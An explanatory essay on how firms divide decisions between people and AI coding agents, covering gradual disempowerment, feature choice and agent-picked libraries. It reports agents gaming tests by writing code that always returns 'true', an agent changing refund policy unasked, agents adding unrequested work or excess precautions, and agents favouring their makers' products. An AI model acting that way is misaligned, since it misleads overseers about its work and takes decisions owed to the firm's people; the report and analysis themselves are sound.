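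The list of decisions will also be incomplete, since an agent often faces choices that nobody foresaw. The firm needs a default rule for these, such as requiring the agent to stop and ask whenever a choice affects money, personal data or what a customer sees.

### How delegation grows past what people agreed

The way a firm divides decisions between people and AI in January may no longer match what happens in December, and competition is one reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms will face intense pressure to hand authority to AI systems as these get better and faster at making decisions, because a company that keeps strict human oversight may fall behind those that don't. If a rival changes its refund terms in an afternoon and the cottage firm takes a week because the owner is slow to answer the agent's questions, someone will suggest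 letting the agent decide without the owner.

A management target for AI use can create the same pressure inside a firm. A team that has to show that agents write 80% of its code will look worse if it takes work back from them, even for good reasons. Bara expects teams to get around his controls wherever incentives reward speed over correctness. He also observes that oversight becomes harder to justify as AI improves, because each month without an incident makes the checks seem unnecessary.

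Delegation can also grow through small steps that each look sensible. Suppose the cottage firm at first has a developer review every change the agent makes. After two months without problems, it lets the agent merge changes of under 50 lines without review. Later it schedules the agent to work through customer complaints overnight. One customer complains that the refund deadline is confusing, and the agent tries to simplify it by changing it from 14 days to 24 hours. The one-line change is merged without review, although nobody decided to let the agent set refund policy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes loss of control at the largest scale as a build-up of local delegations that are often rational.

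*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes two measures that would slow this down. The first is to name an owner for any change that weakens people's later control, because those who gain from the extra speed may not be the ones who bear the risk. By this standard, the 50-line rule would have needed the business owner's consent, even though it looked like a matter for developers. The second is to separate the right to restrict an agent from the right to restore its freedom. A restriction agreed in advance would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, while restoring freedom would require new evidence and independent approval.

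Bara's scheme also makes it harder to move an agent up than to move it down. To move up, an agent must complete at least three work cycles at the lowest of four tiers, five at the second and eight at the third, with errors below a set limit. Any team member can move it down immediately without permission. The numbers are Bara's estimates, and he has not tested the scheme in a real organisation. Making it harder to move up still seems right, since people who benefit from delegation will push for more of it anyway.

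### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of drift, across a whole civilisation, could permanently deprive people of influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, states and cultures now broadly serve human interests, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's labour and thought. People easily overlook this dependence because it has always existed. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to keep its citizens educated and reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

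If AI replaces most human work, people lose income and bargaining power, and institutions lose a reason to care about them. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may produce those results more effectively than people did. According to the paper, one system is unlikely to rescue another. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and if the state supported people who had lost their wages, they would depend on the state. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not be able to regain it.

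While a software firm needs programmers, every change passes through someone who can question it or refuse to make it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A firm could then lack the people to take decisions back from AI agents, even if the agents turned out worse than expected.

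The main objection is that organisations can and do reclaim authority. Amazon, for example, has tightened its rules for AI-assisted code changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out resistance, conflict and changes of mind, so that society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. His critique is theoretical and uses history mainly for illustration, but it identifies a real gap. A firm that annoys its customers with a refund policy nobody chose has a strong reason to put a person back in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also doesn't count dependence or temporary delegation as permanent disempowerment unless people have lost every realistic way to restore their influence.

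Kulveit and colleagues anticipated that people might notice and coordinate, but they argue that the pressures on each system spread to the others, including the ones people would use to resist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds the idea of a reversibility threshold, beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would rationally pay for it. The paper does not specify where that threshold lies, so nobody can yet tell how close a real institution is to it.

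Whether delegation can be reversed depends heavily on scale. In a firm, somebody has the power to change the rules quickly, and can test whether the change works by taking back one type of decision for two weeks. If the work stops, the firm has learned that its delegation was less reversible than it thought. Humanity has no such person. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that it has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Even if a thousand firms could each reverse their own delegation, competition could keep any of them from going first. The objection is therefore convincing for a single company that keeps the necessary people, but much less so for an economy.

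### Who should make the allocation

Executives have the clearest claim to choose which decisions to delegate, since they have authority over the whole organisation and already decide how much risk it takes. But few executives would know that an agent can destroy booking records with a one-line edit. Engineers would know this, and they can judge better than anyone else how much work a change would take. They also benefit from delegating, though, because their work goes faster when the agent stops asking questions, and they never had the authority to delegate the refund deadline.

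In practice, the person who configures an agent's harness may determine which decisions are delegated, perhaps without realising it. When the focus group discussed vibe coding, one participant remarked that "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". The same could be said of decision-making authority. If the harness allows an agent to merge payment code without asking, an executive's policy that people control payments has no effect.

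In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) separate carrying out a change from the authority to accept the risk that remains after testing. Their example is an order system that uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancelled and for orders that timed out before payment. Agents can quickly add a separate "expired" status throughout the code, but someone still has to decide what happens when a payment arrives after the timeout, how the new status affects refunds already in progress, and who can accept the changed behaviour.

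In some organisations, one person has the final say over such risks. In others, several people hold authority that nobody can normally override. You can't tell which kind an organisation is by counting approvals, because five managers may all sign off on a change and still answer to one boss who can overrule them. But if a compliance officer's refusal is final, the chief executive can't hand that officer's decisions to an agent. Wang and Liu present this as a theory that still needs testing, but it provides a usable starting rule that nobody may delegate a decision whose risk they have no authority to accept.

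At the cottage firm, the executives set the bands and name the decisions no agent may make. The business owner scores how uncertain the refund deadline is, and the engineers score how hard it would be to change. Whoever writes the harness turns the result into instructions and permissions. That person may tighten them alone but needs the business owner's signature to loosen them. In a two-person firm, one person may do all of this, and the best available safeguard is then a written record the other can read.

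Someone should also check that the harness does what the table specifies. According to van Heesch and colleagues, the field has no established way to do this, and good output is weak evidence because the task may have been easy or the model strong. A more direct test is for someone other than the harness's author to give the agent a request that deliberately omits the refund deadline and see whether the agent stops to ask.

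## Deciding what gets built

Coding agents can change what a product does without anyone in charge of the product deciding to change it. They fill the gaps in vague requests, and some start work that nobody requested. Many firms used to decide what their product should be by choosing between requests, but building with agents takes so little effort that people no longer have to choose.

### Two refund systems from one request

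Suppose the cottage firm gives two agents the same request, "let customers cancel a booking and get a refund". The first agent sets the deadline at 24 hours before arrival, refunds the full price and covers every booking. The second sets it at 14 days before arrival, keeps a 10% fee and covers only bookings made after launch. Three customers have each paid £900.

| Customer | First system | Second system |
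|---|---|---|
| Cancels five weeks ahead | £900 back | £810 back |
| Falls ill five days before arrival | £900 back | Nothing |
| Booked before launch, cancels five weeks ahead | £900 back | No online refund, because the old terms apply |

Both systems would pass a test based on the wording of the request. The first treats a sick customer generously but may leave the firm with an empty cottage in July. The second protects the firm's income, but the firm loses some goodwill.

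Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, quote a practitioner who described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context Before Code*, encountered this when they used AI to build a platform on which project teams share an assistant. The tools could write the code for updating the assistant's memory but couldn't infer which parts of a conversation to keep, so the developers had to work out a policy. Early versions also lacked the filter that stops one project from reading another's data.

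### When agents ask and when they assume

In everyday use, agents seldom ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in half of their prompts. In some cases, they probably pushed back because they had discovered what the agent had assumed.

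In Anthropic's own data, Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The two findings don't measure quite the same thing, since Anthropic singled out complex tasks and the developers in the other study were volunteers who work in public. Still, Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how much less asking they found.

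Agents ask rarely, and they also seem bad at judging when they need to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing or muddling three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks and giving agents a way to ask for them. On the software tasks, four models succeeded 67% to 85% of the time with full information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. The researchers chose gaps that nobody could guess, so the drop is steeper than it would be in ordinary work, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Still, the agents resolved only about a quarter to a third of the gaps, and many of their questions were irrelevant. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, so this weakness may shrink.

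Newer models do much better when someone tells them to ask questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when given the full requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the main comparison, completed 67% after asking.

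The simulated client could answer every question, no matter how many it was asked, but a real business owner may not have thought about the refund deadline until somebody raises it. In the conversations behind the Upwork jobs, an average of about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, so one round of questions at the start won't catch everything.

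One way to find gaps in a request is to have a model write several programs from it and see where they behave differently, as the two refund systems did. ClarifyGPT does this but asks too many unnecessary questions, which is partly why a rival method, *CONTRA* (2026), was designed. *CONTRA* points out that two programs may also differ because one has a bug. Methods that instead let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

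### Work that agents start themselves

Some tools propose changes without a developer's request. GitHub's Dependabot, which is older than coding agents, checks whether a project's outside libraries have newer or safer versions and opens pull requests to update them. Sentry, which collects errors from running software, has an agent, Seer, that looks for the cause of an error and can draft a fix. Google's coding agent Jules can run jobs on a schedule and suggest improvements to a project. A developer normally accepts or rejects each proposed change, although teams can let some updates merge automatically.

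A developer is the right person to judge a fix for a crash, because everyone already agrees that the software shouldn't crash. But a proposal based on customer feedback may change the firm's policy. Suppose an agent notices that many cancellations involve illness and opens a pull request that waives the refund deadline for anyone who ticks a box marked "ill". A developer who checks only the code could approve the change before the business owner has heard of it.

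The choice of source also affects what the firm considers. An agent that works from error logs will detect that one customer's payment crashed, but not that another never booked because no cottage was listed as having step-free access. If the agent produces ten proposals a week and people produce two, the agent largely sets the agenda, even when people can reject everything it suggests.

The firm can deal with this by separating repairs from changes. An agent may open a pull request to restore behaviour that people have already agreed on. Before writing any code that changes what customers can do or what they pay, it should send the business owner a short proposal to weigh against requests from staff and customers.

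### What limits a product when code is cheap

When developers' time was scarce, every feature waited in a queue, and someone had to argue for putting it ahead of the others. People also gave up on some ideas before they reached the queue. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), Justin McCarthy, a co-founder of the security company StrongDM, writes that engineers might have wanted a full working copy of an outside service to test against, but never proposed it because they knew their manager would refuse. His team has now built copies of Okta, Jira, Slack and several Google products.

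The queue kept out good ideas as well as bad ones, so losing it is partly good news. But the queue also meant that somebody had to decide what to build. Suppose the cottage firm receives 40 requests a quarter and its developers can build eight. The owner has to turn down or postpone the other 32. With agents, the firm could build all 40. But if the owner needs three hours per feature to settle the rules and check the result, and has 60 hours to spare, she can do this properly for only 20. Agents will choose the rules for the other 20 unless she postpones those features.

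As the number of features grows, so does the number of ways they can conflict. Eight features form 28 pairs, while 40 form 780. Most pairs never affect each other, but somebody has to notice when they do, such as when a new refund feature also lets customers turn a gift voucher into cash.

Money can still limit what gets built. McCarthy suggests that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, puts this at about $20,000 per engineer per month and doubts that many businesses could afford it. He also points out that a competitor may be able to copy a new feature within hours, which weakens the case for building things simply because you can.

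### Who gains the power to build

People who know a subject well but don't program have gained the most. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, each of the ten largest occupational groups succeeded in code-producing sessions at a rate within seven percentage points of software workers. The strictest measure of success required both a favourable judgment from the classifier and hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. By this measure, software workers succeeded in 34% of these sessions and everyone else in 29%. If partial success is included, the figures are 89% and 88%. Managers succeeded slightly more often than software workers, perhaps because they are more likely to tell Claude when they get what they want.

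Expertise in the task mattered more than occupation. Across all kinds of sessions, apparent novices reached the strict standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or better. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert here even if she has never used its programming language. Likewise, the cottage firm's head of customer support may well be better placed than a developer to build a refund tool.

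But these figures measure whether people got what they wanted. Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the software afterwards, and a session can count as a success even if the user forgot to ask for something important. The head of support could confirm that refunds work without realising that any customer can cancel someone else's booking. A professional developer might have refused to release the tool until somebody fixed that.

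Some evidence suggests that the risk is real. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code from the sessions they studied. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where agents had written more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. The comparison is between ways of working, not between professionals and amateurs, and the tasks may also have differed. In *The Semi-Executable Stack*, Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues (2026) point out that software built by non-specialists has historically tended to increase the need for engineering discipline.

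Professional gatekeeping was never a very fair way to choose features. It favoured people who had a budget or a friend in the development team, and developers could informally veto features even though this was rarely part of their formal role. It seems reasonable to let anyone build a tool for their own use and to keep a professional check on anything that handles other people's money or data. The check would then happen at release, where it matters most, rather than before coding starts.

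### A professor who read almost none of the code

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one person deciding what to build while agents did the building. Over 12 weeks in the spring of 2026, one of the paper's authors, a software engineering professor, used Claude to build a system that makes teaching materials accessible to people with disabilities. US public universities faced a legal deadline, and many instructors were fixing slides and readings by hand. The system adds descriptions to images, corrects the reading order and records the reason for each change. It processes one of his slide decks in about a minute for roughly $1.

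The professor began by testing whether a model could describe mathematical figures, then built a tool for PowerPoint. Colleagues asked for PDF support, so he added it, along with Word and Excel. Once people at several institutions were using the system, some reported that documents passed the standard accessibility checkers but had lost part of their meaning. He decided that passing those checkers was no longer enough for a document to count as done, and built his own, based on the accessibility standard itself. An agent working only to satisfy the original checkers would have had no reason to do this.

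He set the goals, acceptance criteria and architectural direction, and decided what to deploy. Claude wrote about 420,000 lines of production code. He deliberately inspected almost none of it, to find out whether code quality would hold up without people constantly reading it.

He kept the work under control by studying failures. When agents made a mistake, he asked whether it was an isolated bug or a sign of a missing rule. If a rule was missing, he either added an automatic check or changed the design to make the mistake impossible. For example, he first had a team of agents audit the boundaries between the system's parts. As the code grew, the audits became expensive and inconsistent, and the code began to depart from its intended structure. He replaced the audits with a catalogue of the parts and ordinary programs that enforce the boundaries the same way every time. Agents also kept breaking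 rules they hadn't been told about, so he built a mechanism that finds the rules that apply to the files an agent is about to change and adds them to its instructions.

By the end, the tests, checks, documentation and tools came to 1.16 million lines, nearly three times the size of the product. They included 577 code analyses made for the project. Human judgment was by far the largest expense, since the professor's salary accounted for $50,000 of the roughly $60,000 total cost.

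The case shows that an expert can keep control of the product decisions and deliver a working system while reading almost no code, but not how often this would work. The professor had 16 years of experience in the field and full authority to change anything in the project. In a company, the person who spots a recurring failure may only be able to ask another department for a patch. He also helped analyse his own work, although a colleague independently recoded ten of the 88 incidents and mostly agreed with him. There was no comparison project, and much of the evidence for quality comes from checks he designed. He later applied the lessons to two smaller projects, which started faster but still produced new kinds of failure.

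The paper also reports that the professor used the agents obsessively, neglected personal relationships and suffered physical strain from long sessions.

### A team that forbids reading code

The StrongDM team's charter, which McCarthy published in February 2026, forbids people to write or review code. Their job is to specify what the software should do and correct the system that builds it. The team had three people when Willison visited in October 2025, and its software manages users' permissions across several services. He remarked that security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build this way.

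The team's agents soon learned to cheat on narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore writes scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stores them where the coding agents can't see them. A model then judges the results. The team's main measure, "satisfaction", is the fraction of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. The copies of Slack and other services let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour.

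McCarthy gives no defect rates, so outsiders can't tell how well this works. Software can also score well overall and still fail every customer in a particular situation. If 980 of 1,000 simulated cancellations satisfy the customer, the score is 98%, but the 20 failures might all be people who cancelled exactly 14 days before arrival, because the software treats that day as too late. A firm needs to know which runs failed, and for anything involving money it needs rules that hold every time.

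StrongDM relies more than the professor does on a model to judge whether the result is good enough. In both projects, though, people influence the product through the specification and the checks. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software.

This approach would also be hard to copy. *Software Design in the Agentic Age* (Verraes, 2026) describes a retreat of about 60 industry leaders, where people who run such "dark factories" said the factories are very hard to set up and require highly skilled engineers. One participant worried that organisations without those skills would try anyway. The group also disagreed about whether the specification or the code should be the authoritative account of what the software does. If it is the specification, whoever can edit it controls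 the product, and a firm should guard it as carefully as its main code.

### Deciding before the agent starts

A firm that wants people rather than the agent to choose its features needs to make most of those choices before the agent writes code. A short written statement of intent is enough for most features. *RealSWE* (2026) recommends explaining the motivation for a new feature and the desired behaviour for a bug fix. Claudino and colleagues add measurable limits, explicit exclusions and a marker for anything undecided. One practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

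| Part of the statement | Refund feature |
|---|---|
| Reason | Customers who want to cancel have to phone, and support staff can't keep up |
| Rule | Anyone who cancels at least 14 days before the arrival date must get the full price back on their card |
| Exclusion | The feature must not change the terms of bookings made before launch |
| Undecided | Whether staff may waive the deadline; the agent must not build a waiver until the owner decides |
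| Acceptance | Cancelling 14 days ahead returns £900, cancelling 13 days ahead returns nothing, and clicking twice pays once |
| Owner | The business owner, by name |

The evidence that careful specifications help is encouraging but weak. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top-scoring third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the better-specified projects also had about four times as many contributors, so they may have differed in other ways too. The results for bug density were mixed.

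A person should set the acceptance criteria. The agent can suggest cases, such as a cancellation at midnight on the last day, but the owner has to decide what should happen in each. The owner should also keep a few cases where the agent can't access them, as StrongDM does. The instructions should limit extra precautions too. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), developers would accept 38% of runs without changes when the agent had done unnecessary defensive work, and 78% when it had not. Agents were better at stopping when the instructions specified how much testing to do.

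Each feature needs one named owner who can change its rules or remove it. A committee would be too slow, because an agent's question about a deadline needs an answer the same day.

Before any work starts, the owner should also consider building nothing. The firm can't rely on the agent to raise that option. *TurnFlow* (2026) includes a simulated gym operator who knows only basic web programming and asks for a simple booking page, then keeps adding features such as payments and subscriptions. One model, Kimi-K2.5, eventually stopped and told the user that this was no longer a simple project, but an OpenAI model agreed that a basic version could realistically be built in a weekend.

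The owner should write down what will happen if the firm doesn't build the feature. If only four customers a month ask to cancel, answering the phone may be cheaper than maintaining a refund system. The decision whether to build should come before anyone sees a prototype, because it is much harder to reject something that already seems to work. If a firm has approved every proposal for three months, rejecting one probably isn't a real option there.

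When this process fails, the product ends up with behaviour that nobody chose. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case where one agent reviewed another's plan for a software library. The review raised the question of what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. Nobody had requested that function, but the coding agent added it, and the change failed its tests. An agent working alone solved the same task with a smaller change.

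To find features that nobody decided to build, a firm can pick ten things its customers can do and trace each one to a request, a reason and a current owner. If a feature traces back only to an agent's suggestion that someone merged without comment, the owner should now decide whether to keep it. Support staff can also help, since they are often the first to hear about a rule that nobody in the firm remembers making.

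## Architecture and technology chosen by the agent

Even after a business owner has settled every rule about refunds, someone has to choose the payment library, where to store refund records and how to separate the booking code from the payment code. If no person makes these choices, the agent does, and the firm may have to work with the results for years.

### Five ways an agent sets the architecture

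Konrad and colleagues surveyed six coding tools and found five mechanisms by which agents make architectural decisions without announcing them.

Different models structure their code differently, so a developer who picks another model from a menu is making an architectural choice, though hardly anyone sees it that way. The division of the task also affects the architecture. If one sub-agent gets the booking files and another gets the payment files, that split tends to become a boundary inside the system. When a firm hasn't written down its own rules, the agent defaults to whatever was common in its training data.

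Scaffolding means generating the skeleton of a new project. The author of a template chooses its framework, database, login system and hosting service before the firm makes its request. An agent that builds a whole project from a one-sentence request makes all these choices at once. The last mechanism is the integration protocol, which governs how the system connects to other services. Some tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Some older tools write connections that tie the system to their own platform.

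Someone may have chosen the model, the template and the protocol before a developer types anything. A firm that reviews only the finished code will therefore find these choices only after other code depends on them.

### One chatbot from three prompts

To illustrate the mechanisms, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, using the default settings throughout and a different prompt each time.

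| What the prompt asked for | Size | Main parts of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of frequently asked questions | 141 lines, 2 files | A loader for the list and a chat handler |
| Return the customer's intent, a confidence score and key details in a fixed, checked format | 472 lines, 4 files | A format checker, automatic retries and a fallback answer |
| Use tools to search a knowledge base, look up an account and pass the customer to a person | 827 lines, 6 files | A registry of tools, a loop that runs them and a SQLite database |

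The researchers requested different capabilities in the three prompts, although they describe them as one task in three wordings. A chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that repeats stock answers, regardless of who writes it. The researchers ran each prompt only once and offer the result as an illustration rather than proof.

The agent added parts that the prompts didn't request. The third prompt, as quoted, doesn't mention a database, and the second doesn't specify what should happen when an answer fails the format check. Some additions were unavoidable, since a model that can use tools always needs code to run them. But a person could have chosen a different way to store the data, or decided to send failed answers to a human.

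### Which tools agents prefer

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested whether wording affects which tools the agent picks. The study used 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", across three Claude models and four new projects. It phrased the requests for each category of tool in five ways, ran everything three times, and never named a product. Rephrasing a request changed the most common pick in about a quarter of cases. The type of project made more difference than the phrasing.

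Claude Code wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 252 (12%) of the 2,073 answers that contained a clear main pick. Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. It made up 9% of picks for payments but 69% for feature flags, the switches that turn a feature on for some customers. In the Python project, Claude Code built the login system itself every time.

When Claude did pick a product, it often picked the same one. It chose Stripe in 91% of the payment answers, so the cottage firm would probably get Stripe whether or not anyone had compared fees. Stripe may well be a good choice, but Ong and Vikati can't tell whether Claude picks a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data. They also used Claude to extract the picks from its own answers, and a manual check of 50 found about 85% accurate.

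Newer models more often write custom code instead of choosing an existing product. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the questions and found that custom code made up 21.4% of picks by Claude Fable 5 and 20.5% by Opus 4.8, compared with 11% to 14% for the three earlier models. For caching, which keeps frequently used data quick to reach, the share rose from zero with Sonnet 4.5 to 57% with Fable 5. Fable 5's reasons were sometimes sensible, for example that a program running on one server doesn't need a separate caching product. In another case, it wrote its own login code, which the firm would then have to maintain, because the commercial service required an account that only a person could open.

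An older study by Twist and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026), found something closer to the opposite habit. When tested outside any coding agent, eight language models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases and defaulted to Python even when the task called for a faster language.

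Agents have less room to choose technologies in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency, an outside library that the project relies on. The agents also used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. These results are compatible with Amplifying's findings because technology decisions are concentrated at the start of a project. Amplifying started with nearly empty projects, while most pull requests change a project whose main technologies somebody has already chosen.

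At that rate, a firm that merges 1,000 agent pull requests a year would see about 13 that add a dependency. That is few enough for a person to examine each one, which is worth doing given the security risk. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes, including updates and removals, and found that agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time. It put the net security effect of agents' changes at −98 and of people's at +1,316. These are totals rather than rates, so the size of the gap means little, but the negative total means that agents' changes made security worse overall.

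### When the agent's maker has an interest

Some of an agent's preferences favour products owned by the company that made it. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same questions to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI had acquired Statsig, which sells feature flags, and Codex picked it in 27% of its answers on that subject. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never picked it. Anthropic had acquired Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and Claude Code recommended it 63% of the time, against 13% for Codex. Ong cautions that this doesn't show deliberate steering, since differences in training data or documentation could produce the same pattern.

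A later comparison, *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), found more lopsided results. Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 of its answers about which company's AI model to build on. Two Chinese agents never put their own makers first when asked in English, but did so in about half their answers when asked in Chinese.

The language of the question changed other choices too. Chinese vendors appeared in 1% of Kimi K3's English answers and 32.5% of its Chinese ones, although every request came from a US internet address. Kimi K3 apparently inferred the customers' location from the language. A Chinese-speaking developer at a British cottage firm could therefore get a text-message service suited to Shanghai, and would have to notice the wrong assumption to correct it.

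Amplifying, which published all these comparisons, sells software companies measurements of how often agents choose their products, so it benefits if people believe that agents are gatekeepers. It did publish the raw answers from the February study, so others can check the counts.

For a firm, the conflict of interest matters more than the motive, so whoever approves a tool should know whether the agent's maker owns it. Asking another company's agent can expose a preference for the maker's own tools. It is a weak check on whether to build or buy, because Codex and Claude Code had the same top answer in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those the answer was custom code.

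### When many firms inherit the same defaults

Konrad and colleagues point out that three popular app generators, Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, all default to the web technologies React, TypeScript and Tailwind. This makes it easier to hire people who know the system and to find help online. It also means one flaw can reach many firms at once.

Suppose 1,000 firms each need a payment library, and one of the four available has a serious flaw that nobody has found yet. If the firms split evenly among the libraries, 250 are exposed. If agents send 900 firms to one library and the rest split evenly among the other three, there is a one in four chance that 900 firms are exposed and a three in four chance that about 33 are. The average is still 250. Each firm's risk has barely changed, so none has much reason to choose differently, but in the worst case almost all of them now face an emergency in the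 same week.

The calculation assumes that each library is equally likely to be the bad one. Popular libraries get more scrutiny, which helps, but they also attract attackers. Lulla and Zhang note that malicious packages already rely on predictable choices, for instance by using a name very close to a well-known one.

The defaults may also reinforce themselves. Ong and Vikati suggest that when agents recommend a tool, people publish more code that uses it, and later models learn from that code. They can't test this with their data.

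Firms that use an agent's custom code instead of a shared library may still have the same flaws. The same model could give many of them nearly identical login code, and when someone finds a security hole in it, no maintainer will publish a fix or know which firms to warn.

### When a model update changes the technology

In one of Amplifying's test projects, the choice of library for talking to the database depended almost entirely on the model. Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma in 79% of its answers and Opus 4.5 in 40%, while Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, a newer rival. Each model gave only about 15 answers, so the 40% figure is rough, but the drop from 79% to zero is unlikely to be chance. When Amplifying reran the full set of questions on Fable 5, the most common pick had changed in six of the 19 categories it compared.

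Suppose the cottage firm's agent used Prisma to build the booking system in spring. The supplier then updates the model, and in autumn the firm asks for a separate app to schedule cleaners. Although the request is of the same kind, the agent now uses Drizzle. Either library would do, but two developers must now maintain both, and the firm never decided to switch. Such a switch is less likely within the booking system, where the agent can see which library the existing code uses.

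A firm can treat a new model like any other major upgrade and put someone in charge of it. Where the supplier allows it, the firm can stay on a fixed version until that person has given the new model about ten standard requests in an empty project and compared the technologies it picks. Each request needs more than one run, because about a quarter of prompts in the February study led to different tool choices across three identical runs.

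### Context files and lists of libraries

The easiest way to regain control of these choices is to write them down where the agent will read them. The cottage firm could use its context file to require the payment provider's own library for all refunds and to have the agent ask before adding any other. The firm could also list the libraries it allows and those it forbids.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarises the mixed results of research on whether context files help. One study found that the files made agents faster, while others found that they raised costs with little or no improvement in how many tasks agents completed. Agents followed explicit instructions well but gained nothing from general overviews of a project. Prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code" were the most helpful rules. Agents followed instructions less closely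 as a session went on.

Task completion is the wrong measure for this purpose, though. A file that makes the agent use the library the technical lead chose is useful even if the agent finishes no more tasks than before. The findings support a short file of specific rules, mostly about what not to do. Each rule may worsen the agent's performance, since in another study that Ghimire and Damian cite, adding structural requirements cut the share of tests that agents passed by 27 percentage points on average.

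A context file can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 claims about file and folder locations in the context files of 3,346 open-source projects against the code, and estimate that only 2.2% were actually wrong. When code moved and made a claim out of date, somebody corrected it 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit.

Rules about structure did worse. The researchers could test 184 rules about which parts of a system may use which others, such as a ban on importing a certain library. They confirmed that the code already violated 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of the 33 continued to be violated. In 26 of the 33 cases, the violating code was older than the project's first context file. One project banned a library that its code already imported in 107 places. The true share is probably higher than 18%, because the researchers' checker missed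 violations in five of 40 rules that had seemed to hold.

Many of these rules probably describe the architecture that the team wants. A new colleague who found 107 exceptions would ask someone about them, while an agent has an instruction that conflicts with 107 examples, and nobody has yet shown which it follows. New violations were rare, at 14 in 7,480 commits. Commits with signs of agent help broke rules 1.8 times as often as the rest, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

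The solution is to mark each rule as a fact or a goal. For example, "Don't import the old payment library" becomes "New code must not import the old payment library. The 12 files that still do are on this list, and we are replacing them."

### The build-versus-buy study

No controlled experiment has yet shown which of these instructions change an agent's choice of library. Lulla and Zhang have designed one and registered nine hypotheses in June 2026, before collecting any data. The results do not appear to be public.

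Claude Code and Codex will add features to five partly built programs, such as a web server and a message broker. Each program has five stages and comes in Python and JavaScript versions, which makes 100 sessions per condition, and the conditions differ only in configuration. At each stage the agent must either write something itself or import a library, and the task description doesn't hint at either option.

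| Subject | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Context file | An instruction to prefer libraries, or to prefer custom code, changes what the agent does |
| Skills | The same instruction works less well in a Skill, a set of instructions that the agent loads when it judges them relevant |
| Library search | A tool for searching libraries changes how often the agent uses one |
| Approval settings | Agents ask about libraries more often when they can't bypass approval |
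| Strength | Agents obey a prohibition more often than a preference |
| Habit | An agent told only to use a library keeps choosing the same few |
| Lists | Lists of allowed or forbidden libraries change which one it chooses |
| Complete disclosure | Agents leave out some new libraries even when told to list them all |
| Accurate disclosure | Agents list libraries that don't exist or that the code doesn't use |

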